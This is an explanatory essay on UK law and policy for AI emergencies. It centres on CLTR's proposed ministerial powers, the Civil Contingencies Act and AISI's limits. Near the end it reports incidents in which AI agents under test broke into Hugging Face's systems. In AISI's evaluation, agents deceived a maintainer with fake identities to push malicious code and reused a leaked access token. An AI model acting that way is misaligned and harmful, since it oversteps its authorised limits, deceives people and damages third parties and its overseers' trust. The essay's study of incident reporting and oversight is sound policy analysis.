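# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's case for UK emergency powers over AI

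## The think tank, the AI Security Institute and the promised AI law

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that works on extreme risks, including AI. It argues that if an AI system caused or enabled serious harm to the public, British ministers could not make the company behind it act quickly enough. It wants Parliament to give ministers that power in advance, so that in an emergency they could make AI companies hand over information and restrict access to their models. The central claim of CLTR's September 2025 report is that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as quoted by the lawyer Tom Whittaker in a summary for the firm Burges Salmon (Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

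Whether that is right depends partly on general emergency law, above all the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and partly on how Britain regulates AI outside emergencies. Britain has hardly any rules for the most capable models.

CLTR dates from 2020, according to a TIME profile of Jess Whittlestone, then its head of AI policy. Its AI work covers the regulation of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), misuse, risk management inside AI companies and the government's response to AI incidents, according to a copy of its web page in Longterm Wiki's *AI*. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the 2025 report, was CLTR's director of AI policy when it came out. He came to CLTR from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then responsible for AI, where he had led a £10 million programme on detecting disinformation, according to *Tommy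 Shaffer Shane*, a profile by the American think tank CNAS. Whittlestone later became a senior adviser, and by April 2026 GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs* listed Hobbs as director.

Before CLTR argued for emergency powers, it wrote a 2023 briefing paper with CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, that called for tackling risks in the design and training of AI systems as well as at deployment. Two years later, Shaffer Shane told TIME's AI newsletter that preparing for emergencies meant "accepting that you're not going to have those types of interventions", and that more dangerous models would be in wide use than anyone would ideally want. Whittlestone describes the broader strategy in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, which recommends drafting rules that have no political chance today so that they are ready when the political mood changes.

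So the proposal is a fallback for a country that has not regulated the AI models themselves. How much Britain needs it depends on how limited its existing arrangements are.

### Regulation at the point of use

Britain has no AI regulator. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK policy on the website of the research organisation GovAI, the government had settled by 2022 on a "pro-innovation" strategy under which existing regulators would govern AI lightly, at the point of use, and nobody would regulate the underlying technology directly. For example, the medicines regulator looks at AI in medicine, and the Legal Services Board looks at AI in legal work. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe AI innovation.

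Baroness Lloyd of Effra, then a minister at DSIT, defended the approach in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). She said that AI has a wide range of applications, and that regulators who know their sectors also know the risks to consumers and the competitive landscape. Lord Markham, a Conservative, added that no single regulator could cover health, defence, education and the media.

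This is a reasonable argument against having one regulator for all of AI, but it is much weaker when a model is dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use. If a general-purpose model turned out to be very good at finding flaws in software, a financial regulator could tell banks to tighten their defences, and a health regulator could warn hospitals. But neither oversees the developer, which decides when to release the model and can change its safeguards.

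Ritchie makes this point in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* by comparing AI to road safety, where Britain has rules on how people drive and separate rules requiring cars to have seatbelts. If the public needs a model to resist attempts to disable its safeguards, the government can ask the developer once, or ask thousands of businesses that use the model but cannot alter it. Ritchie is campaigning for a regulator, but the engineering point is valid regardless.

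Both sides could point to events in 2026 to support their case. Anthropic, an American AI company, judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, and chose which organisations would get early access. The British government had no formal say in that choice or, Ritchie adds, in the US government's later decision to cut off non-Americans from Fable, another Anthropic model, after its release. Lord Young of Acton, by contrast, told the Lords that Anthropic had sent Mythos to British testers without any law requiring it, and cited this as evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to be safe. But that was one careful decision by one company, and Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, had warned a few minutes earlier that a more profit-driven developer might not hold back.

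Lloyd said that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That leaves room for the kind of exception her party had promised in 2024, covering the few most powerful models.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the nearest thing Britain has to an authority on frontier models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities and study how to make them safer. Lloyd told the Lords that by June 2026 they had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. AISI also passes its findings to the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. According to the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing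 when Anthropic gave selected partners access to it.

This is a good record for an organisation with no power to compel companies to cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, states in its summary that AISI "is not a regulator" and warns that, while cooperation is voluntary, a company may launch a model that AISI has not seen, keep quiet about incidents, or do nothing when officials disagree with it about a model's safety. If AISI's testers think a model is unsafe and the company's own staff disagree, the company can still release it.

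That last possibility matters most for CLTR's argument. Voluntary cooperation works when the company agrees with the government or loses little by complying. In an emergency, ministers might want a company to withdraw a profitable service from millions of customers within hours, on evidence the company disputes. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment and the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

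Tarassenko described AISI as a unit within DSIT that a future government could repurpose or close overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill did not come up in the ballot that gives such proposals parliamentary time.

Legal powers might damage the cooperation AISI already gets, because companies may share less with its testers if their admissions could reach a regulator. Ritchie treats this as a serious objection, and answers that AISI and the regulator should be separate, with strict limits on what information they share. Companies may also have a reason to avoid voluntary testing as models become more hazardous. If AISI warns a company about a new danger, the warning might later support a negligence claim against that company. Both concerns are predictions about incentives, and there is little evidence yet on either.

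### The promised law, 2024 to 2026

Labour went into the July 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That February, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said a statutory code would require AI companies to share information about their testing. The new government's first King's Speech, which set out its planned laws, repeated the aim of placing requirements on these developers. But neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what the requirements would be, as the law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Nover writes in *From Sunak to Starmer* that the government had been set to announce a bill, but pulled it from the speech at the last minute for undisclosed reasons.

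Lawyers next expected the bill in March 2025, according to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025), but it did not appear. In June 2025 the government postponed it for longer, by at least a year, and this time gave a reason. The Guardian's report, as relayed by Tech Monitor, quoted Kyle on plans for a more comprehensive bill that would deal with copyright as well as safety. The original plan had been a narrow bill on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Unnamed sources suggested that the next King's Speech might come in May 2026.

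Widening the bill probably made it harder to pass, because it tied safety rules for a handful of companies to the dispute between AI developers and the creative industries over training data. Peers were still complaining about that dispute a year later. In September 2025, CLTR still hoped the bill would include its proposals, and it published its report to coincide with Labour's annual conference.

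The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, as Jones (2026) reported for a privacy professionals' association in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. Three weeks later, in the Lords debate, Lord Harper asked Lloyd why the government had changed its approach. She repeated the case for regulating at the point of use. Peers, including Watson from her own benches, said the government had abandoned its pledge, but Lloyd did not. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, also Labour, asked whether ministers would make testing before deployment compulsory for high-risk AI. In reply, Lloyd praised AISI's collaboration with the laboratories but did not commit to compulsory testing. Keir Starmer's government had produced no bill to require it by the time he left office.

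Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. On 21 July he abolished DSIT and promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to the Cabinet. City AM covered both moves on the same day, and its headlines quoted opposite reactions. *'Phenomenal waste of time'* (Koopman, 2026) covered the abolition, and *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet* (Koopman, 2026) covered the promotion. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) judged that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government. In September ministers admitted that parts of DSIT had still not been assigned a place elsewhere in government (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

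Narayan explained the missing bill at Labour's 2026 conference by arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI beyond human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) reported on 8 October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that Narayan was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

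John Buyers, an AI specialist at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the legal position. The owners of unlicensed material may sue a developer who trains a model on it, but that does not make training illegal. Even if Narayan were right about the law, his argument would not address CLTR's emergency, because he was talking about building models in Britain, while most of the advanced models that people in Britain use come from American and Chinese firms. Copyright law is little help with models trained abroad, as Breese's own example shows. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

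By the end of November the government's tone had changed considerably. On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said the speed and nature of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. He also read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI's leaders warned in it that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that they remained highly uncertain, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who questioned him, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

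Burnham's response was mainly diplomatic. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement:

- human control, with the ability to tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- openness about risks, including quick reporting of incidents;
- independent checks on developers;
- AI that serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

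He would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

The Commons committee had just found that British law lacked requirements for prompt incident reports and independent checks. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models, but he did not announce a law requiring either. The only bill mentioned in his office's account was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which places new duties on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. Some parliamentarians wanted to add AI powers to it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, asked whether the laboratories would follow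 the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the companies directly, and that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed.

They may well mean it. But the Manchester summit is not until November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). A compact between governments also would not by itself give a British minister the power to order a company to do anything. In early December 2026, almost two and a half years after the election, the binding rules Labour promised still did not exist.

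## What ministers can already do in an AI emergency

If ministers had to give orders to an AI company now, they would probably use Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which lets them make temporary law, known as emergency regulations, without first passing a bill. Part 2 does not mention AI, but it can cover AI because it defines an emergency mostly by the damage threatened, whatever the cause. It is hard to say how well the Act would work against an AI company, because no government appears ever to have used Part 2.

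### When ministers may act

Under section 19, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or part of it. War or terrorism also counts if it threatens serious damage to the UK's security. A threat to human welfare qualifies only if it involves or may cause one of eight listed harms, which include loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of health services, transport, communications or the supply of money, food, water or energy. The event may happen outside the UK.

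An attack that closed hospitals or cut off electricity would qualify easily. The theft of a frontier model's parameters would qualify less easily, because ministers would have to argue that it might lead to one of the eight harms. Ministers can add the disruption of other services to the list, but only after both Houses of Parliament approve a draft of the change, so they would need to do it well before a crisis.

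Section 21 sets three conditions. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. New provision must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it, and the need must be urgent.

The necessity condition is easier to meet than it looks, because ministers do not have to prove that no other law would do. It is enough that relying on existing law would risk serious delay, that ministers cannot find out in time whether they can rely on it, or that it might not be effective enough. Doubt about whether an older statute applied to an AI company would therefore help them meet the condition.

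The monarch normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister, a secretary of state or a Treasury commissioner can make them alone. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds the lower rank of minister of state, so a more senior colleague would have to sign. Whoever signs must declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with human rights.

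### What they may order

Regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do. For example, section 22 allows them to ban activities, confiscate property, override existing laws and create offences. They may also let a minister issue written or spoken directions. This power might be the most useful in a fast-moving AI incident, because the regulations would not have to specify every technical step. The home secretary could order a company to disable one function of its model, then order something else an hour later if the attackers had found a way round.

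Section 23 limits the regulations. Every provision must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency. Regulations may not conscript anyone, ban strikes, change criminal procedure or amend the Human Rights Act. They can create only offences that a magistrates' court (or a sheriff in Scotland) can try, with a maximum penalty of three months in prison and a level 5 fine.

Parliament votes on the regulations after ministers have made them. Ministers must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. They lapse after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it has to be recalled. These requirements would not delay the initial order. They would matter more if a developer needed months to repair a model, since ministers would have to remake the regulations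 every month and win a vote in each House every time.

### An invented attack on hospitals

Suppose someone is using a frontier AI model to break into hospital computer systems across England. Several hospitals have cancelled operations, and the National Cyber Security Centre expects more attacks within hours. The model runs in data centres in the United States. Its developer has no servers in Britain and disputes that the model is responsible.

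The attack meets the definition of an emergency because it disrupts health services and may lead to deaths. The need is urgent. Necessity is only a little harder to show, because the ordinary criminal law on hacking punishes the attackers but does not let a minister tell the developer to cut them off.

Ministers could then make regulations requiring the developer to hand over records of the suspicious accounts, suspend those accounts and disable the functions the attackers were using. They could also require British internet providers to block the model, and hospitals to disconnect vulnerable systems.

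Ministers would have to act proportionately, and defenders use these models too. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan reported that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. If hospital security teams were relying on the same model as the attackers, blocking it nationwide could leave the hospitals worse off. Ministers could more easily justify acting against the suspicious accounts first.

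The most useful order, telling the developer to cut off the attackers, would also be the hardest to enforce. British internet providers can block British users, but the attackers could be anywhere, and only the developer can cut them off. Section 23 requires regulations to specify the parts of the UK in relation to which they have effect, and nothing in Part 2 deals expressly with foreign companies. Parliament can legislate for conduct abroad, and emergency regulations can do what an Act can, so ministers could argue that the order bound a foreign developer. They might still be unable to make it obey, and any new law would have the same problem. Several of the leading American developers have London offices, which would at least give ministers someone to serve the order on.

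The penalties are weak, though less so than they look. A level 5 fine was £5,000 when Parliament passed the Act, and in Scotland it still is. In England and Wales it has generally been unlimited since 2015. But a prosecution would come long after the attack, and three months in prison would do little to deter executives in California. Ministers might try giving the High Court power to order compliance, so a company that refused would be in contempt of court. The cap in section 23 applies to criminal offences and does not obviously rule this out, but nobody has tested this approach.

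Someone also has to draft the regulations, check them against human rights law and define terms such as "model" and "access" for the first time, while hospitals are turning patients away. Lawyers could probably produce something in hours with a template, but without one they might write an order that the developer could not carry out or could easily evade.

A week earlier in the scenario, testers at AISI have found that the model can break into hospital networks, but no one has yet used it to do so. The Act's wording gives ministers some room to act at this point. Section 21 requires an emergency to be about to occur, and section 19 defines an emergency as a situation that *threatens* serious damage, so an emergency can begin before anyone is hurt. A minister could argue that a widely available model with this ability already threatens such damage. The developer's lawyers would reply that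 a test result is not a threat, and that if it were, ministers could regulate any risky technology by decree, 30 days at a time. A court might well side with the developer, unless there was intelligence that somebody was planning an attack. This is probably the most serious gap in the Act, because an order would do the most good with a week's warning.

### Why ministers did not use the Act for Covid-19

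The Covid-19 pandemic was the obvious occasion to use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but ministers instead imposed lockdowns in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and asked Parliament for further powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that ministers had known about the virus too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the 2004 Act, so a court might have struck down any regulations made under it. But Mason writes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that the reasons for not using Part 2 "remain disputed in Whitehall's folk-memory".

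Section 21 does not exclude emergencies that people saw coming. If it did, as Rees-Mogg's view implies, the Act would be a poor tool for AI, because ministers have been warning about AI-enabled attacks for years. The section requires the need for new provision to be urgent, and a minister can expect attacks in general without knowing that one will hit a particular set of hospitals tonight.

Ministers may also have passed over Part 2 during the pandemic because they had an easier law to use. The 1984 Act already let them restrict people's movements, and it gave them 28 days to get Parliament's approval, rather than the seven allowed under Part 2. They would have no such alternative in an AI emergency, so their choice in the pandemic is weaker evidence than it seems of whether they would use Part 2. They also could not count on passing a new law in time. The Coronavirus Act took six days to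 get through Parliament, which was very fast for a law but would be far too slow for the hospitals.

### Online safety, telecoms and product safety law

Of the other laws that might help, the Online Safety Act 2023 has the heaviest penalties. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. The Act also applies to foreign companies with British users. But as Parliament passed it, the Act covers only search engines, pornography sites and services where users encounter each other's content. Some chatbots fall within it, for example because they search the web. The Act's duties would hardly apply to someone privately using a model to break into a hospital's network, because that person is not sharing content with anybody. Even in an urgent case, Ofcom would have to persuade a court that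 the company was probably breaching one of those duties.

Telecoms law gives ministers more direct control, though over different companies. They used the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 to order operators to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, from Britain's 5G networks. If an operator had built a dangerous AI model into its own network, ministers could use the same powers to restrict that use, but the order would not affect the model's other customers. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets ministers direct Ofcom to suspend a telecoms provider to protect public safety or national security. But an AI developer is not a telecoms provider, and suspending a whole network to stop one model would also cut off hospitals.

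The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 let authorities order recalls, which seems closer to what an AI emergency might need, but they were written for consumer goods. They would cover a toy with a chatbot inside, but a model that customers use over the internet does not fit easily under the word "product", and the patients in the hospital scenario are not its consumers. Recalling an open-weight model might not work, because anyone can keep a copy.

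None of these laws would let a minister tell the developer in the hospital scenario to restrict its model. That leaves Part 2.

### Is the old law enough?

Shaffer Shane, who wrote CLTR's report, told TIME that relying on "20- or 50 year-old legislation" never meant for AI might not be the best approach. He said ministers might pull levers and find that "they're not really attached to anything". He did not name the laws, but one is presumably the Civil Contingencies Act, which was 20 years old at the time.

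The Act's age alone is not much of an argument against it. Part 2 is deliberately broad so that ministers can deal with threats nobody thought to list. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, described Britain's approach to planning as "all-hazards" in evidence to a Lords committee in July 2026 (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*). Separate emergency laws for each danger would leave gaps, and the next threat might fall into one. The hospital scenario mostly supports this view, since the Act covers the attack and allows nearly every order ministers would want to give, even though it was written without AI in mind.

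Once the conditions in section 21 were met, regulations could order a data centre in Britain to close. Some campaigners for new powers do not mention this. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the Commons in June 2026 that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre (Hansard, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*). He is right that no minister has a standing power to do it.

The government could have argued that ministers already have the powers they need, but it has not. When it rejected calls for an AI "kill switch" in September, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to Slashdot's repost of the report, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection applies to any British access restriction, including one made under Part 2. A month later,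 in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "use every power at our disposal" and to legislate where necessary, but he did not identify the powers.

Shaffer Shane's other complaint is that officials would be "scrambling" for levers when they needed to act within hours. This is much harder to answer, but it is partly a complaint about planning. According to Mason, Britain entered the Second World War with a "War Book", a set of manuals with instructions for each department, including checklists and staffing rosters. The government stopped maintaining one in 2004, the year of the Act. Hargreaves told the Lords committee that officials were now rebuilding the war books for armed conflict.

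Something similar for AI might contain draft regulations, a phone number for each developer, and a list of what each developer can switch off within an hour. Ministers could prepare all of this without a new law, but they do not seem to have done so yet. In an October statement, Narayan described the government as "taking the first steps" on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office acknowledged on the same day that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

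The Act may change in any case. Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the National Resilience Committee that the Act was due for its five-yearly review, and described it as an arrangement that came with the peace dividend after the Cold War. The UK Government (2026) has since asked the public for views. CLTR is not alone in doubting Part 2, which Mason reports is widely regarded as inadequate for a war with an equally powerful enemy.

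CLTR's case is strongest on access to information, which better planning would not fix. Ministers can use Part 2 only if they are satisfied that an emergency exists or is imminent. The evidence may be in the developer's records, which ministers cannot demand until they have made regulations under Part 2. AISI can ask to see the records but cannot insist. Police can seek evidence through the courts once they are investigating a crime. But if a company noticed its model behaving dangerously before anyone had committed a crime, no British law would clearly require it to tell the government.

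## CLTR's proposal, from incident report to ministerial order

CLTR was trying to get ministers better information about AI well before it asked for emergency powers. This work began with *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a paper it wrote with CETaS. The paper said that most information about where AI risks arise stays inside the industry, and that developers often have little incentive to share it. It suggested that developers tell government bodies what each model is for, how much computing power was used to train it and how it performed in tests. Officials could keep the answers in a central register. The paper also proposed that, once models were in use, somebody should collect incidents more systematically, both accidents and deliberate misuse, and look for patterns.

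They were more tentative about enforcement. They listed nine possible measures, including licences for developers, legal liability for harm, and "red lines" to keep autonomous AI agents away from functions like power supply, but recommended only that the government "explore" licensing, registration and liability. None of the nine is an order to a company during an emergency.

### The 2024 paper on incident reporting

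In *AI incident reporting* (June 2024), Shaffer Shane pointed out that authorities in aviation and medicine already collect reports of failures and investigate them, and argued that Britain's plans for AI lacked an effective equivalent. Incident reports would show regulators how AI was going wrong in practice, so that they could correct their approach. They would also help officials coordinate the response to a major incident and then investigate its cause, and give AISI and the government's central AI risk team early warning of larger harms.

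Without such a system, Shaffer Shane expected DSIT to miss four kinds of incident. The first was failure in highly capable models, such as discrimination or an agent pursuing the wrong goals. The second was failure in the government's own AI, such as wrongly cutting off someone's benefits. The third was misuse, including disinformation campaigns and work on biological weapons. The fourth was harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which might manipulate people who trusted them or give them dangerous advice. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals would count as misuse, but much of the list has little to do with emergencies.

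Shaffer Shane wrote that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014, which is the paper's best-known figure. The reports come from a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse*. They include a deepfake of Keir Starmer and some inaccurate pictures of Second World War soldiers by Google's Gemini model. Few people would call the Gemini pictures a safety incident. The count also leaves out incidents that companies noticed and kept quiet about, which are the ones a reporting system would add. The figure shows that AI often goes wrong in public, but it is poor evidence of how often ministers miss something serious.

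The three recommendations were modest. DSIT should create a system for reporting failures in the government's own use of AI, perhaps by expanding the standard under which public bodies publish details of their algorithms. It should ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps were. It should also build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

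All three concern reporting and the capacity to handle reports. None would let a minister shut down a model, and none would immediately require companies to report anything. Digital Watch compares the central hub CLTR wanted to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates plane crashes but does not itself ground aircraft.

### The 2025 report and its four aims

CLTR asked for powers over companies fifteen months later, in *Preparing for AI security incidents*. The report almost certainly came out on 30 September 2025, the date given in Longterm Wiki's copy of CLTR's website. TIME, which saw the report in advance, said CLTR would publish it on the Tuesday of Labour's conference week, which was the 30th. Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon gives 25 September.

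The report contains 34 proposals that CLTR wanted in the AI bill, according to TIME. Shaffer Shane modelled its framework on Britain's approach to biological security, with four aims:

- **Anticipation:** the government gets information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for particular scenarios.
- **Prevention:** the government and companies manage known threats in proportion to the risk.
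- **Preparation:** the country regularly tests and improves its response, with leading AI companies taking part.
- **Response:** the government has strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly in an acute incident.

No government can prevent every disease outbreak, so a sensible one watches for new diseases and rehearses its response. CLTR drew the same lesson from Covid-19 and asked for a national AI Security Strategy to match the existing Biological Security Strategy. Unlike a virus, most frontier models have a company behind them that can close an account or disable a function, so the response to an AI incident may depend on whether ministers can make that company act.

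CLTR wanted the bill to give the government powers in a crisis to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they did and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

An Act would have to be much more exact than this. Gevao says only that the government would hold the powers and that a crisis or an acute incident would trigger them. The orders would go to AI companies. Neither Gevao nor TIME mentions a time limit, a vote in Parliament, a right of appeal or a penalty for refusing. The Civil Contingencies Act, despite its faults, has a 30-day limit, a vote in each House and a maximum sentence.

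The trigger would probably be the hardest part to write. Ministers could not act on a warning if they had to wait for serious harm. But a trigger that required only a risk of serious harm would let them restrict almost any frontier model whenever they liked, and companies would reasonably want a quick way to challenge restrictions in court. The choice also affects how much the new law would add, because a power with the same trigger and time limit as emergency regulations would mostly save ministers some drafting.

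### The hospital attack under CLTR's powers

Suppose CLTR's powers were already law when the invented attack on English hospitals began.

CLTR's proposal would first require the developer to tell the government about the attack, which no law clearly does now. The report might arrive before the National Cyber Security Centre had worked out which model the attackers were using. But the developer disputes that its model is responsible. If the duty covered only confirmed incidents, the company could keep investigating without reporting while the attack spread, so Parliament would need to make it report reasonable suspicions too.

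Ministers could then demand the records of the suspicious accounts without first making emergency regulations. This could be the biggest improvement, since under the 2004 Act they may need those records to show that there is an emergency. CLTR's power might have the same problem if ministers could use it only "during a crisis", which is how Gevao describes it. The anticipation aim suggests a broader power, since it covers information about threats before anything has gone wrong.

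A power to direct the company to suspend the accounts and disable the functions the attackers were using would add less, because emergency regulations can already contain such an order. It would save ministers the hours it takes to draft regulations, and the company's lawyers would have had years to study the definitions. But much of that advantage would disappear if officials had template regulations ready.

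Under either law, ministers could also order an access restriction but might struggle to enforce it against an American developer.

A week before the attack, when the only warning comes from AISI's tests, a report from the company would add little because the government already knows. Ministers would need the power to restrict the model because of a test result. Gevao and TIME both describe the powers CLTR proposes as emergency powers, so the most serious gap in the 2004 Act might well remain.

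### Why CLTR did not ask for licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer would need approval before releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has proposed this for the most advanced general-purpose systems and would require developers to prove that their systems are suitable for release. A regulator with that power could have refused to license the model the hospital attackers used after seeing AISI's results.

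CLTR seems to have chosen emergency powers over regulating individual models mainly for political reasons. TIME presented the report as a way for Britain to prepare for dangerous AI while staying on good terms with the United States. American critics say the European Union's AI Act, which regulates individual models, burdens their companies and has held back Europe's own. An emergency power should attract less opposition because it costs companies very little until the government uses it.

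It would also have been hard to persuade British ministers to adopt licensing. In January 2026 they were asked in a parliamentary question what they could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought posed a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that AI should be regulated at the point of use. Janjeva and colleagues had also warned in 2023 that a licensing regime could take many years to develop and implement.

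Emergency powers may come too late. An attacker who is already inside a hospital network can leave behind software that keeps working after the developer closes their account. A developer cannot withdraw a model once its parameters are public. CLTR's earlier work supports this objection. Janjeva and colleagues wrote that policy would be most effective "at the point in the lifecycle where risk first arises", and for a model with dangerous abilities that point comes long before an attack.

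The campaign group ControlAI would intervene much earlier. Its draft *UK ASI Security Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence. Ministers would also have to list certain skills as signs that a system was getting close to it, including the ability to break into computer systems independently. The model in the hospital scenario might well have that skill.

The objection applies less to CLTR than TIME's account suggests. TIME summed up CLTR's advice as "don't regulate the models themselves", but prevention is one of the report's four aims. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also combined prevention with emergency planning in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND that recommended better protection for model parameters and safer design.

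Licensing would not remove the need for emergency powers either, because testers can miss things and a regulator would still need a quick way to suspend a model it had approved. The risk with CLTR's strategy is that Parliament passes the emergency powers, which are easier to agree on, and ministers then treat the problem as solved.

### Would a duty to report have helped in July 2026?

Emergency powers are of little use if the government does not know what is happening. Two incidents in July 2026 give some idea of how much a reporting duty would help. In both, AI agents targeted real organisations during tests of their hacking abilities.

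In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took a week to notice the breakout, and by then someone had already told the FBI.

A reporting duty on OpenAI would have achieved nothing during that week, because the company had not noticed the incident. A duty on the victim would have worked better, and Britain is expanding that kind of reporting. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) describes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's broader test for when providers of essential and digital services must report cyber incidents. But a hospital might know only that somebody had broken in, so officials would still need the developer to tell them whether its model was involved and whose account the attacker was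 using.

The second incident happened inside the British government. AISI was running a cyber evaluation in which it had given agents access to the open internet and disabled the filters that companies use to prevent misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reported. They found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

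One agent used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. The maintainer rejected it. AISI told GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and helped it to clean up and notify affected users. In its account, published on 4 August, AISI stressed that the agents had not escaped from a secure environment and that the public does not get these models under such permissive conditions, as CyberScoop reported. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary users' models behave, but better evidence of how long an expert organisation can take to notice a problem. AISI's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), dates the activity from 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days.

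A reporting duty would have made little difference here either, because AISI found the problem itself and then acted quickly. The duty CLTR proposed in 2025 would apply to AI companies, whereas AISI is part of the government. The first recommendation in Shaffer Shane's 2024 paper, a system for reporting the government's own AI failures, fits this case better, though he was thinking of public services.

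AISI also found no evidence of real-world harm, so a rule limited to "serious" incidents might have left this one out, though officials would surely want to hear about it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers how to handle near misses like this, and which reports should be mandatory and which voluntary.

OpenAI's account of the same tests contains a better argument for central reporting. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left where anyone could find it. If each company had investigated only its own model, each might have understood only part of the sequence. A government body that received reports from both could put them together.

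Still, detection was slow in both incidents, and a duty to report does not by itself speed it up. A penalty for late reporting might encourage companies to monitor their agents more closely, or less closely if the duty applied only to incidents they knew about. CLTR has since started working on detection. In February 2026 it announced a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" for finding worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems in the real world, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its website.

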